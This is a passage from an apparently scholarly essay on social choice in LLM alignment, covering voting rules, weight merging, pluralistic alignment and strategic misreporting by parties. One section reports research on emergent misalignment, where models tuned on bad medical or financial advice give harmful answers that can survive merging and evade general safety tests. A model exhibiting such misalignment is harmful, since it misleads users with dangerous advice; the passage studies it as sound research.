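Small changes in data preparation change the voting rule. Many developers first replace people's conflicting labels for each pair of replies with the majority's choice. According to the survey, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many others they beat by majority vote. An and Du (2026) make the general point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a training loss acts as an implicit rule for combining preferences.

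A merge can also include hidden votes. A hospital that trains its reward model on comparisons by its staff has in effect taken a Borda count of their preferences. The organiser then averages the hospital's copy with others that may also contain hidden votes.

### Impossibility theorems and explicit rules

Arrow's theorem applies to explicit voting rules more directly than to merging, because these rules take rankings as their input. Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge this, and show how much the choice of rule can matter with 23 people who rank three replies:

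| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and each reply wins under some reasonable rule. The Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority, A's over B, and chooses B.

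Conitzer and colleagues draw the general lesson from Arrow's theorem that a group must weaken independence if it wants to avoid dictators, oligarchies and vetoes. Merging also gives up independence, so the theorem does not support merging, but it means that an explicit rule cannot be neutral. The advantage of an explicit rule is that people can find out in advance what they will lose by giving up independence.

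The Borda count is sensitive to duplicates. Suppose the candidates include a second wording of C, and people have no preference between the two wordings. If a tie counts as half a win, each wording of C now has 36.5 points and B has 37, so C loses because it appeared twice. Language models produce many near-identical replies, so this could easily happen in training. The survey describes a correction that gives less weight to replies in crowded regions, but someone still has to define when two replies are close.

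The survey also describes a way to handle the majority cycle without breaking it at an arbitrary point. A maximal lottery draws a reply at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other reply or lottery would beat it in an average majority comparison. For these 23 people, it picks A 27 per cent of the time, B 64 per cent and C 9 per cent. Among rules that use only anonymous pairwise comparisons, maximal lotteries have essentially the best worst-case guarantee for average welfare. However, two users with the same request may get different replies.

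None of this gives the group reasons for its decision, but Conitzer and colleagues also sketch a scheme that resembles the premise-based procedure. People would justify their rankings by saying how well each reply satisfies each principle on a fixed list. An organiser could put lawfulness and harm on the list. The system would learn a separate rating for each principle, then learn how to combine them.

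### From the rule to the trained model

A trained model may not keep the properties of the rule behind it. In practice, the same parameters score every possible reply, so changing the reward for one reply changes it for others. The survey reports a proof that, with rewards that are linear in a fixed set of features, training can rank reply z above reply y even though everyone prefers y. This happens because matching other comparisons reduces the loss more than matching the unanimous one. The Borda count would rank y above z given the same rankings.

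The evidence from experiments is also mixed. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four rules for combining groups' preferences in a federated setting, where groups help train a shared model without handing over their data. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, which contain 2,554 multiple-choice questions. The shared model was a two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. A central server sent the model's answers to the countries. Each country scored them with its own small model of its population's opinions, and the server combined the scores into one reward for the next round of training.

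The server used the average score, the lowest, the highest, or an adaptive combination that gave more influence to countries the model had served badly so far. In one task, the model had to rank the answer options from most to least popular. A country's score counted the options the model put in the right place for that country, with the most credit for first place. The fairness index in the table below depends on how much the countries' scores vary relative to their mean, and equals 1 when the scores are the same.

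| Rule used in training | Fairness index | Average score | Worst-off country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Lowest | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule did best on fairness and on the average score, but the worst-off country did slightly better under plain averaging. (Srewa and colleagues give 0.61 as the adaptive rule's worst-group score in their discussion, but their results table lists that number as the average.) Training on the lowest score did not protect the worst-off country. One possible reason is that the lowest score can come from a different country on each question, so the rule doesn't consistently help any one country.

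In another task, the model predicted what share of people would choose each option. With a reward based on cosine similarity, all four rules produced predictions equally distant from those of the countries' own small models, by 0.05 on average and 0.06 for the worst-off country. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that these surveys may make agreement relatively easy. Their follow-up, *APPA* (2026), reports a clearer pattern across three families of models, in which averaging under-served the worst-off groups and using the lowest score reduced overall alignment. A new adaptive rule improved the worst-off group's result by up to 28 per cent over averaging.

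In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues found that the treatment of disagreement had larger effects. They collected ratings of model replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and used them to tune seven models. Training on every individual rating reduced a toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.229 for averaged ratings, 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for replies on which all raters agreed. The last reduction was small partly because raters disagreed about 85 per cent of the replies and the consensus rule discarded all of those, leaving less data for training.

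In this case, how the ratings were combined mattered more than whose ratings the models learned from. Models tuned on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models tuned on men's, while the gap between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote was 0.084. However, most people want less toxic replies, so the experiment cannot show which way of combining ratings is fairest when people want opposite things.

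### Keeping the disagreement

Conitzer and colleagues compare strong disagreement to friends choosing a restaurant. If some would hate the majority's choice, the friends can split up and eat in different places. Parties that have each tuned a copy of a model can likewise choose not to merge them. Each party then gets the behaviour it tuned for, and no impossibility theorem applies because the parties form no collective judgment.

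There are also ways to keep disagreement within a single system. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three:

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks for it.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

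All three still require developers to decide whose values count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this work, asks developers to state whose judgments define success, because a country, a region and a smaller group within it may hold quite different views. Developers also need data that separates the groups. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on pooled preference data, argues that comparisons from a mixed population cannot show what its conflicting subgroups want, however large the sample. The survey on social choice offers a partial remedy. One comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one that is evenly and bitterly split, but two can under some conditions.

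Steering is also hard to verify. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that in one of the domains it studied, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's decision process. A hospital could therefore find its steered model's decisions correct and still not know whether the model applies the hospital's values. Parties 2 and 3, for example, both refuse the textbook request, but for opposite reasons.

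Models can be tuned to reproduce the spread of opinion to some extent. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on American survey questions. The average distance between its answers and people's fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen, but it did worse on a test of general knowledge. Tuning on answers from a game show improved general knowledge, but the model cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without punchlines. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may not lose the same abilities.

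A wider spread of answers is not always an improvement, even in ethics. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) compared training to maximise a reward with training to match a distribution of good answers. Maximising the reward worked as well or better on two kinds of moral reasoning task, with two families of models. However, the tasks scored answers against a rubric, so the experiment measured the quality of the answers more than how well they represented a population.

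### Decisions that must be the same for everyone

Separate models work best when each party cares only about the replies its own users get. Party 2 also cares about the replies other users get, because it believes the textbook instructions do damage once they spread. Refusing party 2's users doesn't address that objection if party 1's copy gives the instructions to anyone who asks.

The other forms of pluralism have the same difficulty. A model that lists several opinions about copy protection has still answered the request if one item is the full instructions. A model that reproduces the parties' split by answering a third of the time has an 87 per cent chance of giving the instructions at least once in five independent attempts.

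Some institutions also need a single policy. Conitzer and colleagues mention a federal government that wants one system for all its citizens, and say that adopting two would be like splitting the country. They add that separate systems with different goals may conflict when they interact. The survey on social choice notes that a model fitted closely to one user may also narrow the information that person sees and reinforce their existing views.

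These decisions need some collective procedure, and the choice of procedure is partly political. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that alignment is a matter of governance, and that institutions should give affected communities a way to contest how developers set objectives and evaluate systems. An explicit rule helps with this because people can object to a particular step. Merging coefficients give them much less to object to. However, an organiser can change the coefficients without retraining, while a new voting rule usually requires it.

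The parties could also combine the two approaches by voting on requests where one party's replies affect the others, training the result into every copy, and leaving the copies separate on everything else. They would first have to agree on which requests affect the others, and in the textbook case party 1 might well say that what people do with a book they bought is their own business.

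## How merged models behave when the parties' aims conflict

The parties could skip the work of settling values before tuning if averaging the tuned copies' weights handled their disagreements well. Rewarded soups roughly matched direct training when the rewards were similar, though pooling outputs often worked better than averaging weights. Later experiments with more openly conflicting aims show whether merged models reach the Pareto front, whether each party gets its share, and what happens to traits that only some copies have. Nearly all these experiments use a reward model or an attribute such as honesty in place of a party.

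### Merging compared with direct training

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict because a detailed answer to a dangerous request can be both helpful and harmful. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) used this pair to test how closely a merge reproduces a model trained directly for a given trade-off. They trained adapters for Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, setting w, the share of weight given to helpfulness, to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They then averaged each neighbouring pair equally and compared the results with models trained directly at the weights in between. In the table, a higher helpfulness score and a lower harm score are better.

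| w | Direct: helpfulness | Direct: harm | Merged: helpfulness | Merged: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 2.53 | −0.90 | −0.29 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 5.54 | 1.41 | 4.37 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 7.94 | 3.51 | 8.09 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 | 10.58 | 5.09 | 10.86 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 11.97 | 6.81 | 12.42 |

Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that merging does not reliably match direct training. Excluding w = 0.5, the merged models' scores differed from those of the direct models by an average of 1.11 on helpfulness and 1.18 on harm. At w = 0.3, however, the merged model is both more helpful and less harmful than the direct one. The direct models at 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 are themselves not on the Pareto front, because a neighbouring model beats each of them on both scores. For example, the model trained at 0.6 scored 4.47 on helpfulness and 9.86 on harm, better than the direct model at 0.7 on both. Tsoi and Dönmez trained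 only one model per weight, so some of these differences may be noise.

The two neighbours' influence on each merged model was also predictable, since every score fell within about 0.4 of the midpoint between the neighbours' scores. This supports the view that averaging weights averages aims, but the test was easy because the models in each pair differed by only 0.2 in w and most were already compromises between the two aims. Tsoi and Dönmez did not merge the purely helpful model with the purely harmless one.

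In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) merged copies with more distinct aims. They tuned five copies each of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2: one for helpfulness, one for honesty, one for harmlessness, and two for helpfulness plus one of the other qualities. They compared merges of the five copies with single models trained on a mixture of the data. The table shows the percentage gain over the original model, averaged over the three qualities.

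| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixed by rule of thumb | 3.85 | 0.18 |
| Data selected to reduce conflict | 10.16 | 1.53 |
| Plain weight averaging | 7.39 | 0.04 |
| TIES | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Merging after separating the updates' main directions | 13.00 | 2.45 |
| Yang and colleagues' refinement of that method | 14.97 | 3.36 |

Plain averaging did worse than the best data mixture on both models. The two methods in the last rows did better than any mixture. They break each update into its main directions and adjust these to reduce the overlap between copies. An organiser therefore has some reason to prefer merging to joint training, but not if the merging is done by plain averaging.

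### Some parties would have preferred the original model

A merged model can improve on the untuned model on average and still do worse on one party's aim. Tuning a copy of Mistral for honesty raised its honesty score from 62.2 to 65.2, but merging the five copies by plain averaging produced a model that scored 60.6. A party that cared only about honesty would have been better off with the untuned model. On Llama, the same procedure gave an honesty score of 57.8, higher than any of the five copies achieved.

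A party's share also depends on how the organiser measures it. With Yang and colleagues' own method, Llama's harmlessness score rose by 34.7 per cent, the largest gain of any merge. That score averages SALAD-Bench, which measures safety, and OR-Bench, which measures needless refusals. The OR-Bench score rose from 27.0 to 69.3, while the SALAD-Bench score fell from 91.2 to 89.9. The copy tuned for harmlessness had scored 92.4 on SALAD-Bench, so a party that mainly wanted protection from dangerous replies got less of it from the merged model than from that copy.

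*VC-Soup* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer failure. They tuned adapters for Llama-2 7B towards helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and scored the results with a reward model for each value.

| Model | Helpful | Harmless | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | −0.27 | −0.52 | −3.24 |
| Helpful copy | 2.37 | −2.56 | −6.53 |
| Harmless copy | −1.62 | 1.12 | −14.39 |
| Honest copy | 1.46 | −0.85 | 3.80 |
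| Plain merge of the three | 1.28 | −1.38 | 0.68 |
| One model trained on a weighted sum of the three losses | 1.78 | 0.46 | 2.04 |

The jointly trained model and the honest copy both beat the plain merge on all three values, so the plain merge is not on the Pareto front. The organiser could have served all three parties better by giving the honest copy a coefficient of one. The plain merge is also less harmless than the untuned model.

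With only the helpful and harmless copies, the plain merge did much better. It scored 1.62 on helpfulness and −0.01 on harmlessness, above both the untuned model's scores and the averages of the two copies' scores (0.38 and −0.72). This fits the hypothesis that a merged model serves each party at least as well as the copies do on average. The merge is still not on the Pareto front, because Xu and colleagues found better models by changing the training data.

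### Tuning only where the parties agree

Xu and colleagues argue that merges fail because the copies learn from examples on which the values disagree. For each example and each of the n values, they calculate the gap Δ_i between the rewards of the preferred and rejected replies, after putting the rewards on a common scale. They then measure how consistently the values favour the preferred reply:

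$$\mathrm{VC} = \frac{\sum_i \Delta_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}}$$

The score is 1 if every value favours the preferred reply by the same amount. If one value favours it by 1 and a second by 0.1, the score is 0.77. If the second value instead favours the rejected reply by 0.5, the score is 0.32. In the two-value experiment, Xu and colleagues dropped every example that scored below 0.7, which removes nearly all the examples on which helpfulness and harmlessness favour different replies.

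| Model | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain merge | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Helpful copy, filtered data | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Harmless copy, filtered data | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Merge of the two filtered copies | 2.20 | 0.57 |

Most of the improvement comes from the filter, since the filtered helpful copy beats the plain merge on both values before any averaging. Filtering also brought the updates closer together and made their directions more similar, which is likely to help the average.

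The method filters out disagreements instead of resolving them. In the textbook case, party 1 prefers full instructions to a refusal and the other two prefer the refusal, so a strict filter would drop that comparison. The merged model's reply would then depend on the base model and on what the copies had learned from other requests. Xu and colleagues also found that stricter filtering narrows the range of trade-offs the merged models can reach. The parties have to share their reward models, since the filter scores every example with all of them.

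### A merge that lost what both parties wanted

The worst results come from a simulated robot called MO-Cheetah. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, trained a separate control policy for each of two teachers, both computer programs. Teacher A favored fast running, with a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on low energy use. Teacher B reversed the weights, favoring slower, more economical movement. Both policies started from the same parameters, but not from a pretrained model. Adikari and colleagues averaged the finished policies and measured the return, or total reward, for each teacher.

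| Share of B's policy | Return for teacher A | Return for teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

Both teachers do worst at the midpoint, where each gets about a third of the return it gets at a share of 0.8. Both returns combine the same speed reward and energy penalty, so the table also shows how each changed. Between a share of 0.8 and the midpoint, the speed reward falls from about 4,190 to 1,460, while the energy penalty shrinks only from about 213 to 146. A real compromise would give up some speed to save energy, or the reverse, but the averaged policy had mostly lost the ability to run, even though both teachers rewarded speed.

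Adikari and colleagues' own method found a much better compromise than the averaged policies did. It trains a set of policies on different weighted sums of the teachers' learned rewards. On a welfare measure that gives the worse-off teacher two thirds of the weight, the best compromise from that set scored 4,886, while the best averaged policy scored about 1,840, judging by the returns in the table. The comparison somewhat favours the trained set, because its score comes from the best run among several policies.

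### Why the results differ

The two robot teachers largely agreed, yet their merge was still the worst, so the strength of the conflict cannot explain all of these results. The starting point probably matters more. Unlike copies of a pretrained language model, the robot policies learned their basic skill after their shared start, and may have stored it in incompatible ways. Adikari and colleagues likewise suggest that averaging depends on the models staying in a connected region of parameter space.

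How far the copies move from the base model also seems to matter. *No Task Vector Is an Island* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared merges of specialists trained by reinforcement learning with merges of models that had learned from those specialists' feedback. The feedback-trained models had moved only 60 to 69 per cent as far from the base for mathematics and code on SmolLM3-3B, the only case where the size of the updates was measured. The feedback-trained models were slightly weaker individually, but their merges had the higher average score in seven of eight comparisons. On Qwen3-4B, merging with TIES left their average at 56.2 per cent but lowered that of the original specialists from 57.2 to 55.4 per cent. The study merged models with different skills, not conflicting aims. The updates also differed in direction, so distance may not be the only cause.

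Stronger conflict between aims seems to make language models harder to merge. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, tuning Mistral for honesty lowered its harmlessness by 5.2 per cent, and tuning it for harmlessness lowered its honesty by 5.1 per cent. On Llama the corresponding losses were only 3.4 and 0.3 per cent, and merging produced much larger gains than on Mistral. Two models are too few to separate the effect of conflict from other differences between them.

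An organiser can estimate the conflict in advance by counting how often two aims favour different replies to the same prompt, as Tsoi and Dönmez did. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness conflicted on 2.7 per cent of pairs of replies, and joint training improved both. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted on 77.4 per cent, and training produced a clear trade-off.

The estimate failed on UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. The ratings for helpfulness disagreed with those for honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following on only 16 to 19 per cent of pairs, but no trained model improved on both aims. Many of the models had become long-winded and repetitive, with replies averaging up to about 970 words. When Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed the repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15, a large increase relative to the reference models' scores of 0.43 to 0.60.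 The apparent conflict of values may therefore partly reflect how a reward model scores long and repetitive text.

These experiments support the view that merging averages the copies' aims, but only for copies that stay close to a capable base model and to each other. They cannot test the view that merging combines judgments inside the network, because a final honesty score doesn't show whether the network combined the copies' reasons or only their replies.

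### Traits that the copies share and traits that they do not

Traits that a party did not deliberately train show more clearly what happens inside a merge. Tuning a model on bad advice in one field can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) took publicly released adapters for Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, some tuned on bad medical advice and others on risky financial advice. They merged a medical adapter with a financial one, which had the same emergent misalignment but came from different training. They also merged a medical adapter with a harmless one. The table shows how much of the emergent misalignment remained.

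| Partner's share | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, harmless partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, harmless partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

Shared misalignment mostly survived merging, although the two adapters had learned it from different subjects. This resembles unanimity, even though neither adapter's training data directly taught the trait. By contrast, a trait found in only one of two equally weighted copies almost disappeared, rather than keeping half its strength.

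Averaging the copies' scores for their replies would produce much the same pattern. Suppose one copy gives misaligned answers half the time and the other gives them once in a thousand. Geometric pooling with equal weights would then give misaligned answers about 3 per cent of the time. If both copies gave them half the time, the pooled rate would also be half. The results therefore fit the view that merging combines outputs at least as well as they fit the view that it combines reasons.

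The narrowly trained behaviour survived merging better than the broad misalignment did, a result neither view predicts. When the harmless partner had a share of 0.4, the Qwen medical adapter kept 37 per cent of its bad medical advice but only 10 per cent of its broad misalignment. Zhou and Rodolà found that the trained behaviour is stored more redundantly. When they kept a random 60 per cent of the Qwen adapter's parameter changes, about 30 per cent of the trained behaviour remained, compared with at most about 10 per cent of the broad misalignment. An organiser who tests a merged model only with general questions may therefore conclude that it is safe when it still gives dangerous medical advice.

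A party's merge coefficient was again a poor guide to its influence. In their main experiments, Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the partner's update to match the size of the misaligned one. Without rescaling, one strongly aligned adapter removed both the narrow and the broad misalignment with a share of only 10 per cent. A partner with a small share could presumably also remove a safeguard that only one party had added, though the experiments tested only harmful traits. When the harmless partner had a 10 per cent share, TIES kept 66 per cent of the Qwen adapter's trained behaviour, while a linear merge kept 85 per cent.

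Zhou and Rodolà also found an ability that merging could not produce. They merged two specialist models that answer questions about another model's internal state. One had learned to classify these states, and the other to answer questions about hidden instructions. In a test that none of the models had trained for, they had to find a secret word that the model they were questioning was concealing. The specialists succeeded at most 9.5 per cent of the time, their merges 6.2 to 12.6 per cent, and a model trained on both tasks together 23.7 per cent. Most of the jointly trained model's update could not be expressed as a weighted sum of the specialists' updates.

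This result bears most directly on the internal-judgment view. If one party teaches its copy to recognise unlawful requests and another teaches its copy to recognise harmful ones, joint training might produce a model that weighs the two reasons together. An average of the copies might not, even if it keeps some of each skill. But the experiment concerned finding hidden information, and nobody has shown that the same limit applies to moral reasons.

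### Parties that are real groups

No published study seems to have merged the parameters of models tuned on the values of different countries, political camps or communities, though the data for such a test exist. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* lists several datasets, including GlobalOpinionQA, which records how opinions are distributed within countries, and PRISM, which contains detailed profiles of individual participants.

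In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn survey answers from 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 comparisons between replies. They then tuned separate copies of Llama-3.1-8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. Tuning reduced each copy's error against its country's measured cultural profile by 16 to 28 per cent, but the copies preserved only about 18 per cent of the variation between the countries' profiles. If these copies merged well, that would be weak evidence that averaging can reconcile the countries' values, because tuning had already removed most of the differences.

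*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) suggests another test. It describes a left-wing and a right-wing model, each tuned on publications and books from its side, and a moderate model tuned on separate material meant to integrate both perspectives. Averaging the parameters of the left-wing and right-wing models would show whether the result resembles the moderate model. However, the author tuned the models through OpenAI's service, which does not give users the parameters needed to average them.

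In the closest experiments with real communities, researchers either combined models' outputs or merged models tuned for something other than values. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, a system that combines the outputs of models tuned on texts from different communities, using linear pooling with equal weights. *CultureMERT* (2025) merges the parameters of models trained on different musical traditions, and *Family Matters* (2025) merges models adapted to languages related to Faroese. In the Faroese experiments, merging worked better for fully tuned models than for adapters, and merged adapters generally did worse than the individual language models.

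None of the merging experiments described here tests whether a merged model's answers are logically consistent. They score each reply separately, which can give contradictory answers a higher score than consistent ones. In the textbook case, a merged model that accepts both reasons for answering but refuses to answer agrees with two of the three parties on each question, so it matches six of their nine answers. No consistent set of answers matches more than five.

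## Whether a party gains by tuning its copy insincerely

The experiments on merging assume that each copy reflects what its party wants. But a party that knows the organiser will average the copies may gain by tuning its own towards something more extreme than it wants. The merged model then represents what the parties chose to submit, which may not be what they value.

Suppose five parties have different views on how detailed the model's answers about copy protection should be, and their ideal levels are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. If they all submit their ideals, the mean is 4. If the last party submits 28 instead, the mean becomes 8, its ideal. The median, the middle of the five values, is 3 in both cases.

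A rule is strategy-proof if no party can get a result it prefers by misreporting, whatever the others submit. The mean is not strategy-proof. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, call it arbitrarily manipulable because a single party can move it to any point it likes. The median is strategy-proof as long as every party prefers results closer to its ideal. If a party's ideal is above the median, misreporting can only lower the median or leave it unchanged, and the reverse holds for a party whose ideal is below.

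### When every party exaggerates

If the last party exaggerates, the others have a reason to respond. In the table below, submissions must lie between 0 and a maximum, and no party can gain by changing only its own submission.

| Maximum | Submissions | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 30 | 6 |
| 50 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 40 | 8 |

The parties want the same things in every row, but the result doubles as the organiser raises the maximum. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (2026) proves that stable outcomes of this kind always exist under the mean, and concludes that extreme exaggeration is inevitable in such games. People still use the mean, sometimes with fixes such as dropping the highest and lowest scores, as in skating competitions.

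An organiser who prefers the median can still shift the result by adding fixed votes. As *Obvious manipulations of tops-only voting rules* (2022) explains, Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 which anonymous rules are strategy-proof when they use only the parties' ideal points and can produce every outcome. They are the rules that add one fewer fixed vote than there are parties, then take the median of the fixed votes and ideal points together. With fixed votes at 5, 5, 10 and 10, the five parties above would get 5 instead of 3, and none would have a reason to lie.

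The median doesn't depend on how far out an extreme ideal is, so the last party has no more influence if its ideal is 800 than if it is 8. The median also needs an odd number of votes. With two votes, the usual convention is to take the midpoint, which is the mean. If the two parties' ideals are 0 and 1, the first can then get 0 by submitting −1. Many experiments merge exactly two copies, so switching from the mean to this median would change nothing in them.

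### Medians for whole models

No single copy is in the middle on all of a model's billions of parameters, but the organiser could take the median of each parameter separately. This is strategy-proof for individual parties but not for groups that coordinate. It can also produce a result that nobody wants. If three parties each change a different parameter by 1, the median change to every parameter is 0, so the organiser gets the base model back.

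The geometric median avoids this. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the parties' copies:

$$\theta_{\text{GM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i \|\theta-\theta_i\|$$

With the geometric median, each copy in effect pulls on the result with the same force, however far away it is, so no minority of parties can move the result wherever they like. In the example with three separate changes, the geometric median changes each parameter by 1/3, as the average does.

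The geometric median is not strategy-proof. Suppose there are three parties, and one party's copy is extremely far from the other two. Three equal pulls cancel only if they point 120 degrees apart, so either of the nearer parties can slide the result along a straight line by varying its submission. If that party is honest, the direction from the result to its ideal makes an angle of 60 degrees with the line. The point on the line closest to its ideal is where that angle is 90 degrees, so honesty leaves the party about 1.15 times as far from its ideal as the best lie does.

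El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a rule α-strategy-proof if this ratio never exceeds 1 + α. They prove that the geometric median does not satisfy this for any α, so in some configurations a party can gain enormously by lying. This happens when the other parties disagree strongly in one direction and hardly at all in the rest. The party's best lie is then to submit something closer to the line along which they disagree. If every party does this, the submissions become more polarised than the parties themselves, which strengthens the incentive to lie again. The parties may end up ignoring everything except their main disagreement.

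With enough parties, the possible gain is limited. If the others' submissions come independently from one smooth distribution in five or more dimensions, then with high probability no lie gains much more than a factor of 1 + α, where

$$\alpha = \max_{\|u\|=1}\frac{\|Hu\|}{u^{\top}Hu} - 1$$

H describes how steeply the average distance rises in each direction around the geometric median. If it rises equally in all directions, α is zero. If H's largest eigenvalue is four times its smallest, α lies between 0.25 and 3. An organiser could rescale the space to weaken the pull along polarised directions, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open how to compute the right scaling.

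This guarantee is of little use to a hospital, a publisher and a regulator. It requires many parties, and it assumes that each one cares about the distance between parameters, but these three care about how the model behaves.

### Exaggerated rewards and payments

A party can also misstate its reward. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a company that tunes one model for several groups. Each group reports its size and its reward, scaled so that no score is negative and either the highest score is 1 or all the scores add up to 1. The company maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for differing from the base model.

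Sun and colleagues prove that a group whose lowest score is above zero can always gain by reporting a lower score for the reply it likes least, even if it knows nothing about the other groups. If its lowest score is already zero, some other misreport will usually benefit the group, but finding it requires more information.

Their remedy is to charge each group for the loss that its presence causes the others. If W₋ᵢ is the other groups' total reward minus the penalty, and π* is the model trained for everyone, group i pays

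$$p_i = \max_{\pi} W_{-i}(\pi) - W_{-i}(\pi^*)$$

Suppose party 1 scores an answer 1 and a refusal 0.5, while party 2 scores them 0 and 1. The base model is equally likely to answer or refuse, and the company uses the KL penalty with a strength of 1. Party 1 can report its scores honestly or pretend to score a refusal 0.

| | Honest | Refusal reported as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model answers | 38% | 50% |
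| Party 1's expected reward | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Party 2's expected reward | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Party 1's payment | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Party 1's reward after payment | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Party 1 should lie only if there are no payments. Sun and colleagues show that for many common penalties this payment scheme is essentially the only one that works, apart from charges that do not depend on the group's own report. Calculating the payments exactly takes a lot of compute because it needs an additional training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest using checkpoints from the main run or stopping the additional runs early.

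In Sun and colleagues' experiments, two groups shared a Llama-2 7B model. In one task, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted humorous ones. In another, one wanted faithful summaries and the other wanted good ones. A group could lie by overstating its size or by subtracting some of the other group's reward from its own. Xie and colleagues did the reverse of the second lie when they mixed rewards to improve merges. Both lies benefited the group that told them when there were no payments, but honesty was best when there were. These experiments are the closest to a merge because the candidate models were rewarded soups. But Sun and colleagues tuned the copies on the true rewards, and the lies affected only which soup the company chose. The experiments show that parties can gain by lying to influence the merging coefficients, but they don't test whether parties can gain by tuning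 insincerely.

### Honesty without payments

Parties with different values may refuse to pay each other for influence. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods without payments, in which several people's comparisons of replies determine one model. They show that a single strategic person can ruin the result of an existing method by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that with k people, any fully strategy-proof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare. Such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options, and either can be bad for almost everyone.

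The method they propose instead estimates each person's reward and takes the median for each feature, allowing for uncertainty. It is approximately strategy-proof, and it approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. However, the proof assumes that the developer can set each feature independently. This seems unlikely for a language model, where changing one kind of reply usually affects others.

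These results imply different incentives for the two ways of pooling outputs. Geometric pooling gives the same policy as training on the combined reward, so a party gains from the same exaggeration. Linear pooling amounts to letting one randomly drawn copy write each reply. A party's copy affects only the replies it writes, so the party has no reason to submit anything except the copy it likes best. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) likewise uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategy-proof rule. The drawback of linear pooling is that it rarely produces a compromise.

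### Exaggeration during training

Parties that merge repeatedly can exaggerate at every step. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) analyses parties that train together by exchanging parameters with their neighbours. If each of N parties wants the result close to its own ideal and one party inflates its gradients by a factor of a, the squared distance between the result and that party's ideal eventually falls to (N/(a + N − 1))² of what it would be under honest training.

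Suppose the last of the five parties in the first example multiplies its gradients by 6. The result moves from 4 to 6, and that party's squared error falls from 16 to 4, while the average squared error over all five rises from 4.4 to 8.4. Submitting a false ideal can overshoot the party's true ideal of 8, but multiplying gradients cannot, however large the multiplier is. An insincere party therefore takes less risk when the parties merge throughout training.

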